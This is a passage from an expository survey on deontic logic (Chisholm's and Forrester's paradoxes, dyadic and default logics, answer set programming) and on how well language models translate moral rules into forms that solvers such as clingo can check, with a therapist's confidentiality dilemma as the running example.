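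GPT-4o with KD did best, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). KD also needed the fewest revisions. First-order logic did better on syntax and on common-sense cases, but it was weaker on ethical cases, and both models validated fewer explanations with it overall. It has no built-in "ought", so even the step from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" to "you are permitted to submit it" requires an extra premise, while in KD the step follows from axiom D.

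The result is useful for someone choosing a logic in which these models can find proofs, but it isn't evidence that KD is the right logic of obligation. The score counts only proofs of the intended hypothesis, with no penalty for a logic that also proves things that should not follow. For example, we could add an axiom to KD that every act is either obligatory or forbidden. The axiom is absurd, since it leaves nothing optional, but it is consistent with KD, and every earlier proof would still work. The pipeline's check for contradictory premises would catch the problem only in cases where the new axiom produced a contradiction.

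A successful proof may also depend on a moral premise that the model added. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the hypothesis is that you ought to give it. Farjami and colleagues report that GPT-4o's first revision for KD added a premise close to the conclusion itself, that you ought to treat the patient if saving the patient's life matters most and the reason against treatment no longer counts. KD still produced no valid explanation, and neither did first-order logic or one of the dyadic logics. The other dyadic logic succeeded after the model added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous, a premise many ethicists would accept.

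BENR also does not help settle the dispute over dilemmas. When its ethical cases contain a conflict, the explanation resolves it by weighing the reasons, comparing cases or showing that one reason does not apply, so a logic that rules out unresolved conflicts is at no disadvantage. Farjami and colleagues say that they take no position on how the cases should be decided and are interested only in what explains the decision. To compare KD with P where they differ, a dataset would need examples like Marcus's twins and inferences like Smith's, which are valid in KD but not in P. It would also need inferences that a good logic must not allow, such as the one from conflicting duties to burning down the clinic.

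## Duties that arise when other duties are broken

Most moral codes include rules for people who have already broken them. A therapist who accepts "keep your patients' confidences" may also accept "if you break a confidence, apologise to the patient". The second rule is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies when someone has broken another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, such rules exist because most people neglect their duties from time to time, and it still matters what they do next. Standard deontic logic (SDL) handles these rules badly, so a checker built on it can report contradictions in a sensible code.

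### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the basic example in 1963. In it, Jones's neighbours need help. Let h stand for "Jones goes to help them" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

| Name | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to go | Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O h |
| Rule for going | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(h → t) |
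| Rule for staying | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬h → O ¬t |
| Fact | He does not go. | ¬h |

The English sentences fit together easily, but the formulas are contradictory in SDL:

1. O h (duty to go)
2. O(h → t) (rule for going)
3. O h → O t, from line 2 by K
4. O t, from lines 1 and 3
5. ¬O ¬t, from line 4 by D
6. O ¬t, from the rule for staying and the fact, which contradicts line 5

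Line 4 comes from *deontic detachment*: Jones ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell them, so he ought to tell them. Line 6 comes from *factual detachment*: he is not going, and if he does not go he ought not to tell them, so he ought not to tell them. Each step seems reasonable on its own.

Without axiom D, O t and O ¬t no longer produce a contradiction, but both still follow, and with K they make every act obligatory. Some philosophers had a reason to accept conflicting duties in the previous section, because the therapist might face a real dilemma. Jones faces no dilemma about telling, because he is staying at home and so should not tell his neighbours that he is on his way.

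Another possible repair is to move the O. Each of the two rules can have narrow or wide scope, which gives four combinations.

| Rule for going | Rule for staying | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O ¬t | Contradictory |
| h → O t | ¬h → O ¬t | Consistent, but the rule for going follows from the fact |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Consistent, but the rule for staying follows from the duty to go |
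| h → O t | O(¬h → ¬t) | Consistent, but both rules follow from other sentences |

In English, no sentence on Jones's list follows from the others. The formula h → O t follows from ¬h because a conditional with a false first part is always true. The formula O(¬h → ¬t) follows from O h because Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins with "if he does not go" is true there. For the same reason, O h entails O(¬h → t), "if he does not go, he ought to tell them he is coming", which is the opposite of Chisholm's rule.

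This redundancy can hide real conflicts. A therapist's list might contain both "if I disclose a secret, I ought to tell the patient" and "if I disclose a secret, I ought to hide it from the patient". If both rules are read with wide scope and the therapist has a duty not to disclose, the pair is consistent in SDL, because both rules already follow from that duty.

The combinations also imply the wrong duties. With two wide rules, SDL yields O t, so Jones ought to announce a visit he will not make. With two narrow rules, it yields O(h ∧ ¬t), so he ought to turn up unannounced. In the therapist's case, a narrow rule about apologising leads to a duty both to keep the secret and to apologise for not keeping it, which logicians call the *pragmatic oddity*.

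José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose solution appears below, set out requirements for any repair. Two matter especially for a translation pipeline. The two conditional rules should have the same logical form, and the form of each sentence should not depend on which other sentences are on the list. A language model that translates one sentence at a time cannot choose the scope of "if I disclose, I ought to apologise" by checking which choice avoids a contradiction.

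### The gentle murder

James Forrester's 1984 example needs only one rule. A man ought not to kill his neighbour, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. He does kill him. Let k stand for "the man kills his neighbour" and e for "he kills him gently".

1. O ¬k
2. k → O e
3. k
4. □(e → k), because killing gently is a way of killing
5. O e, from lines 2 and 3
6. O k, from lines 4 and 5 by inheritance
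7. ¬O ¬k, from line 6 by D, which contradicts line 1

Without D, line 6 remains, and "it ought to be that the man kills his neighbour" is unacceptable even if it contradicts nothing.

The derivation is already wrong at line 5, before inheritance leads from gentle killing to killing. In SDL, O e means that in every ideal world the man kills his neighbour gently. Nobody who accepts the rule about gentleness believes that; they believe only that if there is going to be a killing, a gentle one is less bad. The faulty step is therefore factual detachment, which turns a rule for a bad situation into a statement about ideal worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise lists the example with Chisholm's under puzzles about conditional obligation, not under puzzles about inheritance.

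Applying O to the whole conditional does not help here either. The resulting formula, O(k → e), follows from O ¬k, but so does O(k → ¬e), "if he kills him, he ought to do it brutally".

### Ranking worlds from best to worst

SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, so it can't represent the difference between a gentle killing and a brutal one. *Dyadic* deontic logics replace this division with a ranking. They write a conditional duty as a single formula, O(q/p), "q ought to be the case, given p". In system E, which Benzmüller and colleagues used for the data-protection rules in an earlier section, the definition is:

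O(q/p) is true when q holds in every best p-world.

A *p-world* is a world in which p is true, and a best p-world is one at least as good as every other p-world. An unconditional duty to bring about q is written O(q/⊤). Because ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, this duty concerns the best worlds overall.

Chisholm's sentences become O(h/⊤), O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h. The two conditional rules now have the same form. There are four kinds of world to rank: Jones goes and tells his neighbors he is coming (G+), goes without telling them (G−), stays but tells them he is coming (S+), or stays and does not tell them (S−). Each row of the table describes a model.

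| Ranking, best world first | Actual world | False sentences |
|---|---|---|
| G+, S−, G−, S+ | S− | None |
| S−, G+, G−, S+ | S− | Only the duty to go |
| G−, G+, S−, S+ | S− | Only the rule for going |
| G+, G−, S+, S− | S− | Only the rule for staying |
| G+, S−, G−, S+ | G+ | Only the fact |

The top row shows that the four sentences are consistent. The best world is G+, the best world in which he goes is also G+, and the best world in which he stays is S−. The other rows show that the sentences are independent, since each can be false while the other three are true.

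Forrester's sentences become O(¬k/⊤), O(e/k) and k, together with □(e → k). All four formulas are true in a model with three worlds, provided that the man kills his neighbour in the actual world. In the best world he spares his neighbour, in the next he kills him gently, and in the worst he kills him brutally. Inheritance still holds in this system, but only while the condition stays the same. It leads from O(e/k) to O(k/k), "given that he kills him, he ought to kill him". This sounds terrible but is trivially true, because the best worlds in which he kills his neighbour are all worlds in which he kills his neighbour. Every formula of the form O(p/p) is an axiom of E.

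System E is convenient for solvers because a procedure can always decide whether a propositional formula is a theorem of it. But its definition doesn't guarantee that there is a best world. If the only two worlds are incomparable, neither is best. "Every best world is a q-world" is then true for every q, so everything is obligatory. As a result, the therapist's O(¬d/⊤), O(w/⊤) and □(w → d) are consistent in E, just as their counterparts were in SDL without axiom D. A pipeline that switched to E to avoid Chisholm's contradiction would also miss the conflict between C1 and C2.

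The remedy is to require at least one best p-world whenever p is possible. The therapist's conflict then becomes a contradiction again. Both paradoxes remain consistent because every condition in the models above has a best world. The counterexample to killing Mary that Benzmüller and colleagues found for their data-protection rules must also have a best world, so those rules remain consistent under this requirement.

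### What a conditional duty no longer implies

System E avoids contradiction by giving up factual detachment. From "he does not go" and O(¬t/¬h), it does not follow that Jones ought unconditionally to keep quiet. The system keeps deontic detachment, so O(t/⊤) does follow. If a user asks whether Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, the solver will therefore return "yes", which is correct for the best worlds but no use to Jones if he stays at home.

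The data-protection rules have Chisholm's structure, because the duty to erase a person's data applies only after the company has broken its duty to process it lawfully. In SDL, the provers that Benzmüller and colleagues used derived both a duty to erase this person's data and a duty to keep it. In E, the rules yield an unconditional duty to keep it, because in the best worlds the company obeyed the law. To derive the duty to erase the data, which is the answer the company needs, the query has to include the condition that the processing was unlawful.

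So the pipeline has to select which facts go into the condition, and it should not add all of them. If Jones has told his neighbours he is coming and the pipeline adds this fact, it follows that he ought to have told them, since O(t/(¬h ∧ t)) is always true. The philosopher Judith Decew argued that only a *settled* condition, one that nobody can still change, justifies detaching a duty. As long as Jones can still go, he ought to go, and so he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. Once it is too late to go, he ought not to tell them.

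Carmo and Jones build this idea into the logic. Their system distinguishes what is fixed given the decisions people have made, written □ₐ, from what would be fixed whatever they decided. A matter is open (◇ₐ) if those decisions do not settle it. A conditional duty then yields an *actual* duty, Oₐ, under three conditions:

(O(q/p) ∧ □ₐ p ∧ ◇ₐ q ∧ ◇ₐ ¬q) → Oₐ q

The condition p must be fixed, and both q and not-q must still be open. A similar formula, using what would be fixed whatever people decided, gives an *ideal* duty, Oᵢ.

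Suppose Jones has decided to stay at home but hasn't yet spoken to his neighbours. Ideally he ought to go and tell them, Oᵢ(h ∧ t), but actually he ought not to tell them, Oₐ ¬t. These duties don't contradict each other because the operators differ, and the pragmatic oddity disappears because the logic never combines them into one duty. The formula also handles the gentle murder. Once it is settled that the man will kill, he actually ought to do it gently. He has no actual duty to kill, because not killing is no longer an option.

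Both the proof of Gewirth's principle and Singh's formalization of Kant use this system, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. First, "ought" does not seem to have two meanings. The duty to go and the duty to stay quiet look like the same kind of duty, holding at different times. Second, it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action, since Jones cannot fulfil both his ideal and his actual duties. Actual duties have no purpose if only ideal duties guide action, but if only actual duties do, people can escape a duty by deciding to break it. A therapist who resolved to reveal the secret would at once have an actual duty to apologise and no longer have one to stay silent, although they could still change their mind.

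This second objection is serious for a theory of obligation, but a checker can reduce the problem by treating only past events as fixed. It then includes "I told her" in the condition but not "I am going to tell her."

Other repairs change the meaning of "if" and keep a single O. If the two rules are read as counterfactuals, as in "if Jones were not to go, it would be that he ought not to tell them", the four sentences are consistent and independent. But the pragmatic oddity returns, and so does Chisholm's contradiction if the O in the rule for going covers the whole counterfactual. Another proposal treats both rules as defaults, which hold unless something overrides them. In Daniel Bonevac's version, the duty not to tell them follows and the duty to tell them does not. An objection in the encyclopedia is that this confuses a broken duty with a cancelled one. A therapist who carelessly discloses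 a secret has violated the duty of silence, and a logic of exceptions should not treat that duty as lapsed.

### Ross's paradox and a benchmark that disagrees with SDL

Inheritance causes a different puzzle, named after the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross. If you ought to mail a letter, then by inheritance you ought to mail it or burn it, because "you mail it" entails "you mail it or burn it". This inference is valid in both SDL and system E, but most people find it absurd.

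Inferring "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" from "you ought to mail the letter" cannot affect a consistency check, since adding a consequence of a consistent set never makes the set inconsistent. It can, however, make a pipeline's report misleading. In English, "you ought to mail it or burn it" suggests that burning the letter would be an acceptable way of doing one's duty. The formula does not imply this, and the duty to mail the letter remains in the set. A report in English should therefore leave out a consequence when a stronger one is available.

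Researchers who test language models must also decide how to treat such inferences. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 11 one-step patterns, such as inferring "you may" from "you must". They filled each pattern with content that agreed with common sense, content that contradicted it, and invented words, which produced 640 problems. They also wrote syllogisms about duties and corresponding problems about knowledge and possibility. Each model labeled every problem "entailment" or "non-entailment". The prompts gave plain instructions, instructions with one solved example per pattern, or instructions to reason step by step.

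GPT-4o did best on the one-step patterns, scoring 84.2% with plain instructions, 97.0% with solved examples and 85.3% with step-by-step reasoning. Given plain instructions, it accepted the inference from "must" to "may" only 56.7% of the time, although it always accepted the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording explains some of this difference. One problem expressed permission as "can choose to", which GPT-4o reasonably took to mean that looking after your health was optional, so it rejected the inference.

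For Ross's pattern, the benchmark's correct answer is "non-entailment". The table gives the percentage of problems in which each model rejected the inference.

| Model | Plain instructions | Solved examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 80 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Phi-4 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 75 |

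One of the solved examples is the letter case itself, and it labels the inference to "mail a letter or to burn it" a non-entailment. So the two models' perfect scores in that column show that they followed an example. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that such gains may come from superficial pattern matching.

The benchmark differs from SDL on two more patterns, both about permission. It treats the step from "you may travel to Japan or France" to "you may travel to Japan" as valid, although the step is invalid in SDL. It also treats the step from "you may eat cake" to "you may eat cake or cookies" as invalid, although SDL validates it. Together the three patterns make up 160 of the 640 problems, so a flawless translator connected to a flawless SDL solver would score 75%, well below GPT-4o's score from plain instructions. The three patterns also account for 56 of the 82 additional problems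 that GPT-4o got right when given solved examples.

These labels are defensible as a record of how people use "or". But on a quarter of the problems they are meant to differ from SDL's answers, so a model's score on this benchmark can't show whether it would translate reliably for an SDL solver. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the same mismatch would arise for any model.

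### Whether models can translate such rules

None of the patterns in this benchmark is a contrary-to-duty case. The BENR dataset of Farjami and colleagues comes closer because it includes conditional obligations. The two dyadic logics in that study were system E and Carmo and Jones's logic. BENR treats both factual and deontic detachment as correct inferences. Each is plausible for an ordinary duty, but a logic that allowed both without restriction would derive a contradiction from Chisholm's sentences. The results do not score broken duties separately, so neither study measures how often a model translates them correctly.

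The dyadic logics, which Farjami and colleagues describe as able to express such duties, were also harder for the models to write. GPT-4o's syntactic error rate was 1.9% for KD, 5.8% for Carmo and Jones's logic and 12.6% for system E. The dyadic logics also led to a valid explanation less often than KD, in 74.8% of cases for Carmo and Jones's logic and 51.5% for system E. The KD prompt's instruction to ignore tense unless it expresses obligation or permission would cause particular trouble for contrary-to-duty rules, because tense is often the only sign of whether a violation is already settled.

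Suppose the therapist adds a fourth commitment, C4, "if you must lie, lie briefly". Let b stand for "the therapist lies briefly", which entails x, "the therapist lies". A language model might write C4 as x → O b. In SDL this is consistent with O ¬x, so a check of the principles alone will find no contradiction. If the therapist then admits to having lied, the pipeline adds x, the gentle-murder derivation goes through, and the solver reports a contradiction. The report would wrongly suggest that the therapist should drop one of the principles, when the code is sensible and the therapist has violated it.

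The word "must" creates a second risk. In this rule it means "are going to", but a model may read it as an obligation and write O x → O b, "if the therapist ought to lie, the therapist ought to lie briefly". Given C4, axiom D makes O x false, so the rule never applies and causes no contradiction for the solver to report.

A pipeline can find most of these rules automatically. For each conditional on the list, it uses the solver to check whether the condition is consistent with the content of each unconditional duty. Here x contradicts ¬x, so the rule about brief lies applies only when C4 is broken, and the pipeline can write it as O(b/x). If every possible condition must have a best world, O(¬x/⊤), O(b/x) and x are consistent, because worlds can be ranked with no lie as best, a brief lie next and a long lie as worst. Under the same requirement, C1, C2 and B1 still contradict each other.

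## Rules with exceptions: defaults and answer set programs

Most moral rules have exceptions that people leave out when they state them. The strict conditionals from earlier sections, s → O ¬d for a secret told in confidence and g → O w for a woman in serious danger, allow no exceptions, so they can contradict each other even when the therapist's own views are consistent.

The therapist means something closer to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which an earlier section contrasted with all-things-considered verdicts. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross 1930) sorts these duties by their source. C1 would be a duty of fidelity, because the therapist has promised silence, and C2 would be a duty of beneficence, because we can make other people's lives better. Fidelity normally comes first, but it gives way when helping would do a great deal of good and the promise is comparatively trivial.

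Ross adds that an overridden duty remains, so someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress still has a prima facie duty to keep it. He also denies that any principle lets us deduce the final verdict from the prima facie duties. He compares reaching it to judging a poem as a whole when it is beautiful in some respects and not in others. A solver needs such a principle, so anyone who writes rules for it has to settle in advance what Ross left to case-by-case judgement.

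### Reasons as defaults

A *default* is a rule that applies unless something blocks it. We can write s ⇒ ¬d for "if he told me in confidence, then by default I do not disclose it". In a set of lecture slides, Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, proposes that reasons are the conditions of such rules. Some defaults are stronger than others, and the reasoner has to find an acceptable set of them to adopt. Relative to the defaults adopted so far, a default can be:

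- *triggered*, if its condition follows from the facts and the adopted conclusions;
- *conflicted*, if the negation of its conclusion follows from them;
- *defeated*, if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion.

A set of defaults is *stable* if it contains exactly those defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Horty also excludes sets that support themselves in a circle, such as one containing only A ⇒ A. The facts and the conclusions of an acceptable set together yield an *extension*, a body of beliefs or duties that an ideal reasoner could settle on.

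The therapist has the facts s, g and w → d, and the defaults s ⇒ ¬d and g ⇒ w. If neither default is stronger, either can be adopted, but not both. Adopting the first rules out warning her, which blocks the second. Adopting the second requires disclosure, which blocks the first. This gives two extensions, one in which the therapist keeps silent and one in which the therapist warns her and discloses.

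Horty describes two ways to get duties from this result. If something ought to be done when it belongs to *some* extension, the therapist ought to keep silent and also ought to warn her. No extension contains both acts, so the therapist has no duty to do both, which would be impossible, and no duty to burn down the clinic follows. If something ought to be done only when it belongs to *every* extension, neither duty holds, but the therapist still ought to do one or the other. Choosing between these readings means taking a side in the dispute over dilemmas.

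Making g ⇒ w the stronger default should leave only the extension with the warning, but it does so only if the test for defeat takes B1 into account. Under the slides' definition, the stronger default's conclusion must contradict the weaker one's by itself, and "the therapist warns her" does not contradict "the therapist does not disclose" without B1. Both extensions would therefore survive, whatever the priorities.

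Priorities can also be conclusions of other defaults. The therapist might accept, by default, that danger outranks confidentiality wherever the law requires disclosure. Horty also distinguishes outweighing a reason from *excluding* it, which removes the reason from consideration. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a father choosing a school has promised to consider only his son's interests. The harm that choosing a private school might do to public education then doesn't count against that choice at all. In the therapist's case, danger outweighs the duty of confidentiality, while the patient's consent to disclosure would exclude it.

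### Answer set programming

*Answer set programming* is a way to run such rules on a computer. A program is a list of rules of the form `head :- body.`, meaning that the head holds if everything in the body does. A rule with no body is a fact, and a rule with no head is a *constraint*, which rejects any outcome in which its whole body holds.

The language has two kinds of negation. The condition `not danger` holds when the program cannot derive `danger`. *Strong negation*, written `-danger`, means that she is not in danger, and the program has to derive it like any other conclusion. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) suggests translating the first kind back into English as "there is no evidence that" and the second as "explicitly false".

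Here are C1 and C2, with confidentiality giving way to serious danger:

```
confided.                                % 1 He spoke in confidence
danger.                                  % 2 She is in serious danger
ought(silence) :- confided, not excused. % 3 C1
excused :- danger.                       % 4 The exception
ought(warn) :- danger.                   % 5 C2
ought(disclose) :- ought(warn).          % 6 B1
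:- ought(silence), ought(disclose).      % 7 No opposed duties
#show ought/1.                           % 8 Print only the duties
```

The solver looks for *answer sets*, which are stable sets of conclusions. One can check a candidate by hand in four steps:

1. Guess a set of conclusions.
2. Delete every rule with a condition `not p` where p is in the guess.
3. Delete the remaining `not` conditions, since the guess satisfies them.
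4. Derive everything that the remaining rules yield.

The guess is an answer set if it matches the result exactly, violates no constraint, and never contains both p and `-p`.

Suppose we guess the two facts together with `excused`, `ought(warn)` and `ought(disclose)`. Line 3 drops out because `excused` is in the guess, and the other lines yield exactly what we guessed. If we instead guess `ought(silence)` and leave out `excused`, line 3 stays, but line 4 derives `excused`, so the result differs from the guess. The first guess is therefore the program's only answer set. The table shows what happens when we change the program.

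| Change to the program | Duties in the answer set |
|---|---|
| None | Warn, disclose |
| Delete line 4 (no exception) | No answer set |
| Delete line 2 (danger unknown) | Silence |
| Replace line 2 with `-danger.` (known to be safe) | Silence |
| Delete line 2 and change `not excused` to `-danger` in line 3 | None |
| Delete lines 4 and 7 | Silence, warn, disclose |

Without the exception, the solver clingo prints "UNSATISFIABLE", meaning that the program has no answer set. This happens because line 7 rules out opposed duties, as axiom D does in standard deontic logic. The language has no built-in O, so clingo treats `ought(silence)` and `ought(disclose)` as two different atoms. If the author forgets line 7, the program returns opposed duties without an error. Line 6 is needed for a similar reason, because without it the duty to warn would not imply a duty to do what warning requires.

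When it is unknown whether the woman is in danger, the program prescribes silence, just as it does when she is known to be safe. The version with `-danger` prescribes nothing until someone establishes that she is safe. A therapist might reasonably want neither and prefer a rule that requires finding out more. English sentences like "keep confidences unless someone is in danger" don't specify what to do when the danger is unknown, so the person who holds the commitment has to decide.

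Exceptions can be added without changing any existing rule. If the patient agrees to disclosure, adding the line `excused :- consent.` removes the duty of silence. Classical logic can't do this, because adding a formula never cancels a consequence. However, the program treats danger and consent alike, although Horty would say that only consent excludes the duty. It also doesn't record the overridden duty, which Ross thought persists. A line such as `prima_facie(silence) :- confided.` would record it.

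### When there is no answer set

A missing answer set does not always indicate a moral conflict. Suppose the therapist's list contains the advice "if you haven't consulted a supervisor, consult one", and someone writes it as:

```
consult :- not consult.
```

The rule `consult :- not consult.` leaves the whole program without an answer set if no other rule supports `consult`, even if the other rules are consistent on their own. If we guess that the therapist consults nobody, the rule derives `consult`, so the guess fails. If we guess that the therapist consults someone, the rule drops out and nothing else supports `consult`, so this guess fails too. The mistake is the missing "ought", and `ought(consult) :- not consult.` works as intended. In propositional logic, the original rule would be ¬c → c, which is consistent and implies c.

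Default logic has the same difficulty. In Horty's example, one default supports A unconditionally, and a stronger one supports ¬A whenever A holds. Adopting the first default triggers the second, which defeats the first, so the theory has no extension. Horty mentions banning such cycles, generalizing the definition of an acceptable set, or accepting that some theories have no extension.

When a program has no answer sets, a checker can find out why by running it again without its constraints. If answer sets appear, the constraints had rejected all of them, and the conflict between duties is worth reporting. If none appear, the cause is a loop or a clash between `p` and `-p`, and the author should look at the rules first.

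An unresolved conflict can also produce two answer sets instead of none. This happens if each rule gives way to the other:

```
ought(silence) :- confided, not ought(disclose).
ought(warn) :- danger, not ought(silence).
```

Together with lines 1, 2 and 6, these rules yield one answer set with the duty of silence and another with the duties to warn and to disclose, matching Horty's two extensions. Clingo stops after the first answer set unless the user requests more, so a pipeline that doesn't change this setting would present one side of the dilemma as the answer.

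### Ranking violations

A *weak constraint* is a constraint that an answer set may violate at a cost. The solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest total. In the following program, the atoms stand for what the therapist does, and the rule in braces leaves the choice of warning her open:

```
confided. danger.
{warn}.
disclose :- warn.
:~ confided, disclose. [1, confidence]
:~ danger, not warn. [3, safety]
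```

Warning her carries a penalty of 1 because it breaks a confidence, and staying silent carries a penalty of 3, so the therapist warns her in the answer set with the lowest total penalty. That total still includes the penalty of 1, which fits Ross's view of an overridden duty better than an exception that deletes the duty. If we remove the fact `danger`, silence carries no penalty and becomes the best option.

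The choice of 3 and 1 as weights decides the case, though, and Ross thought that how strongly a duty binds us depends on the circumstances. Numerical totals can also always be compared, so weights can't express the view that a patient's trust and a woman's safety are incomparable. Equal weights would only produce a tie. An earlier section gave this kind of incomparability as a reason to doubt standard deontic logic.

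Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, builds a general method on this idea. Hatschka defines the deontic vocabulary in a shared set of rules, then encodes puzzles that trouble standard deontic logic, including Chisholm's paradox, the gentle murder and the Good Samaritan. Hatschka generalizes these encodings into a recipe for each type of obligation and applies the recipes to a driver's duties and to "ethical" versions of Pacman. Hatschka gives two reasons for using answer set programming for norms: deontic logics lack efficient provers, and most of them cannot withdraw a conclusion. In Hatschka's example of an exception, the ban on breaking the windows of other people's homes lapses when breaking one is the only way to reach an injured person.

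Strict and weak constraints can work together. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira use strict constraints to rule out certain acts, such as using someone's death as a means, and then rank the remaining options by their consequences. A therapist could use this approach to separate rules that allow no trade-offs from those that do.

Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, objects to treating conflicts between legal duties as choices about which duty to violate. On Wright's Kantian view, justice requires the system of legal duties to be consistent, so lawmakers must revise the duties until they no longer conflict. A program following this view would state C3's legal duty with its exceptions rather than give it a weight. The argument covers only enforceable duties, but C1, C2 and C4 are also personal moral commitments.

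### "Unless" in SLEEC rules

Researchers working on robots and other autonomous systems have their own format for rules with exceptions. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues proposed a procedure in which philosophers, lawyers and other experts write *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). In their main example, a care robot should open the curtains when a user tells it to. If the user is undressed, the robot should instead leave them closed and explain why, but if the undressed user is also highly distressed, it should open them.

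Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into classical logic. They first have to decide what "unless" means. It is tempting to read "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" as also implying that she misses the meeting if she is in Rome. But one can add "though she may join remotely" without contradicting oneself, so the second claim is only a suggestion and not part of the meaning. They therefore adopt Quine's reading:

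- "p unless q" becomes ¬q → p.
- "p unless q, in which case r" becomes (¬q → p) ∧ (q → r).

Applying this repeatedly turns the curtain rule into three conditionals. If the user asks and is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains. If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, it ought to keep them closed and explain. If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, it ought to open them. Each exception becomes part of an earlier rule's condition. Compiling a rule increases its length at most quadratically, but checking whether a duty follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

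The therapist's rule, "keep confidences unless she is in serious danger, in which case warn her", becomes (s ∧ ¬g → O ¬d) ∧ (s ∧ g → O w). In standard deontic logic this is consistent with s, g and O(w → d), because the duty of silence never arises when she is in danger. If it is unknown whether she is in danger, the formulas imply only that one of the two duties holds. The answer set program would choose silence, because it treats what it cannot derive as false. Troquard and colleagues' program does the same. It tests for undressed users with `not d(X)`, where `d(X)` means that X is dressed, so if a sensor fails to report clothing, the robot treats the user as undressed. This is a sensible precaution for curtains, but it results from how the programmer wrote the condition.

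Troquard and colleagues say that their translation makes it easy to verify that a set of rules is consistent, but a satisfiability check alone can miss conflicts. They represent "obliged to open" and "obliged not to open" as two separate propositional letters, and no formula excludes both. If all the duties in a list are positive letters like these, the formulas are satisfiable whatever the rules require, since we can make every letter true. Adding a formula that forbids opposed duties is not enough, because a solver can then satisfy the list with a situation in which nobody asks for anything and no rule applies. To find a conflict, one has to add the facts of a situation in which the rules apply and run the check again.

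Dedicated tools also handle rules that involve time, such as calling for help within two minutes of a fall. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the rule language, which has "unless" for exceptions and "otherwise" for fallbacks. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) translates the rules into an extension of first-order logic. It proves that some sequence of events obeys all the rules and facts exactly when the translated formula is satisfiable. An older tool, SLEECVAL, uses a formal language for timed processes. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) points out that people without technical training find SLEECVAL's counterexamples hard to interpret.

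### Language models and rules with exceptions

A language model could apply such rules directly, without a solver. Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested this in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), using rules of the form "A is required unless B, unless C". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 cases based on an invented law about spacecraft certification. It failed the other seven again in all ten reruns of each. A prompt that warned about the problem reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April the error rate under the same model name was 1.5%. The paper comes from Aethis, which is deploying a rival rule engine, and that engine's perfect score shows only that it agreed with the formal rules that defined the right answers. The paper is stronger evidence that a model's handling of exceptions can change without notice than that models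 can't handle them.

Alternatively, the model can write the rules and a solver can apply them. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) gave five models a problem in plain English and a short guide to the ASP language. Each model wrote a program, received clingo's output, and either revised the program or accepted the result. The table gives the average accuracy on the three tasks that involve exceptions or conflicting rules.

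| Task | Model alone (%) | Model with clingo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What holds in every answer set | 59.0 | 90.5 |
| What holds in at least one answer set | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| Conflicts with stated priorities | 84.7 | 82.4 |

The first two tasks correspond to Horty's two ways of deriving duties, and the solver helps a great deal with both. It doesn't help with the third, where the text states which rule takes precedence, and Ishay and Lee suggest that models can learn to apply a stated precedence by pattern matching. These scores measure whether the program gave the expected answer to a test problem, but no answer key exists for someone's moral commitments. Because the model also controls when revision stops, it may remove a conflict that it should report.

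Syntax errors are mainly a problem for small models. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), clingo could not parse the final program in 12 of 19 completed runs with qwen3.5-9b, in one of 24 with gpt-oss-20b, and in none with the frontier models. Subtler errors, in programs that do parse, matter more for norms. In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025), which used instructions about spatial positions, some programs had several answer sets because the model had put several facts on one line, separated by commas. In a moral program, the same mistake would make the norms seem to create a dilemma.

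Those error counts come from puzzles and spatial tasks. *PolicyKG* (2026) covers rules about what people must or may do, although it translates institutional policies into a different formal language. Mistral 7B, a small model, sorted 443 policy rules into types such as obligation and permission with 86.9% accuracy, but it classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. Suppose the therapist's code contains the rule "you may disclose a confidence if someone is in danger". As a permission, this rule adds only the exception in line 4. If the model reads it as an obligation, it will write `ought(disclose) :- danger.`, which gives the therapist a duty to disclose even without C2.

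Limiting the model's role can reduce such errors. Camarda and Ianni, in *A Study on Contradiction Detection Using a Neuro-Symbolic Approach*, looked for contradictions in pairs of witness statements. The model wrote only the facts, including which actions are incompatible, while people wrote the rules that define a contradiction. In the therapist's case, a person would write line 7 once and reuse it for every list. The exceptions are harder to write in advance because they vary from one person's commitments to another's.

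## The factual premises that connect one commitment to another

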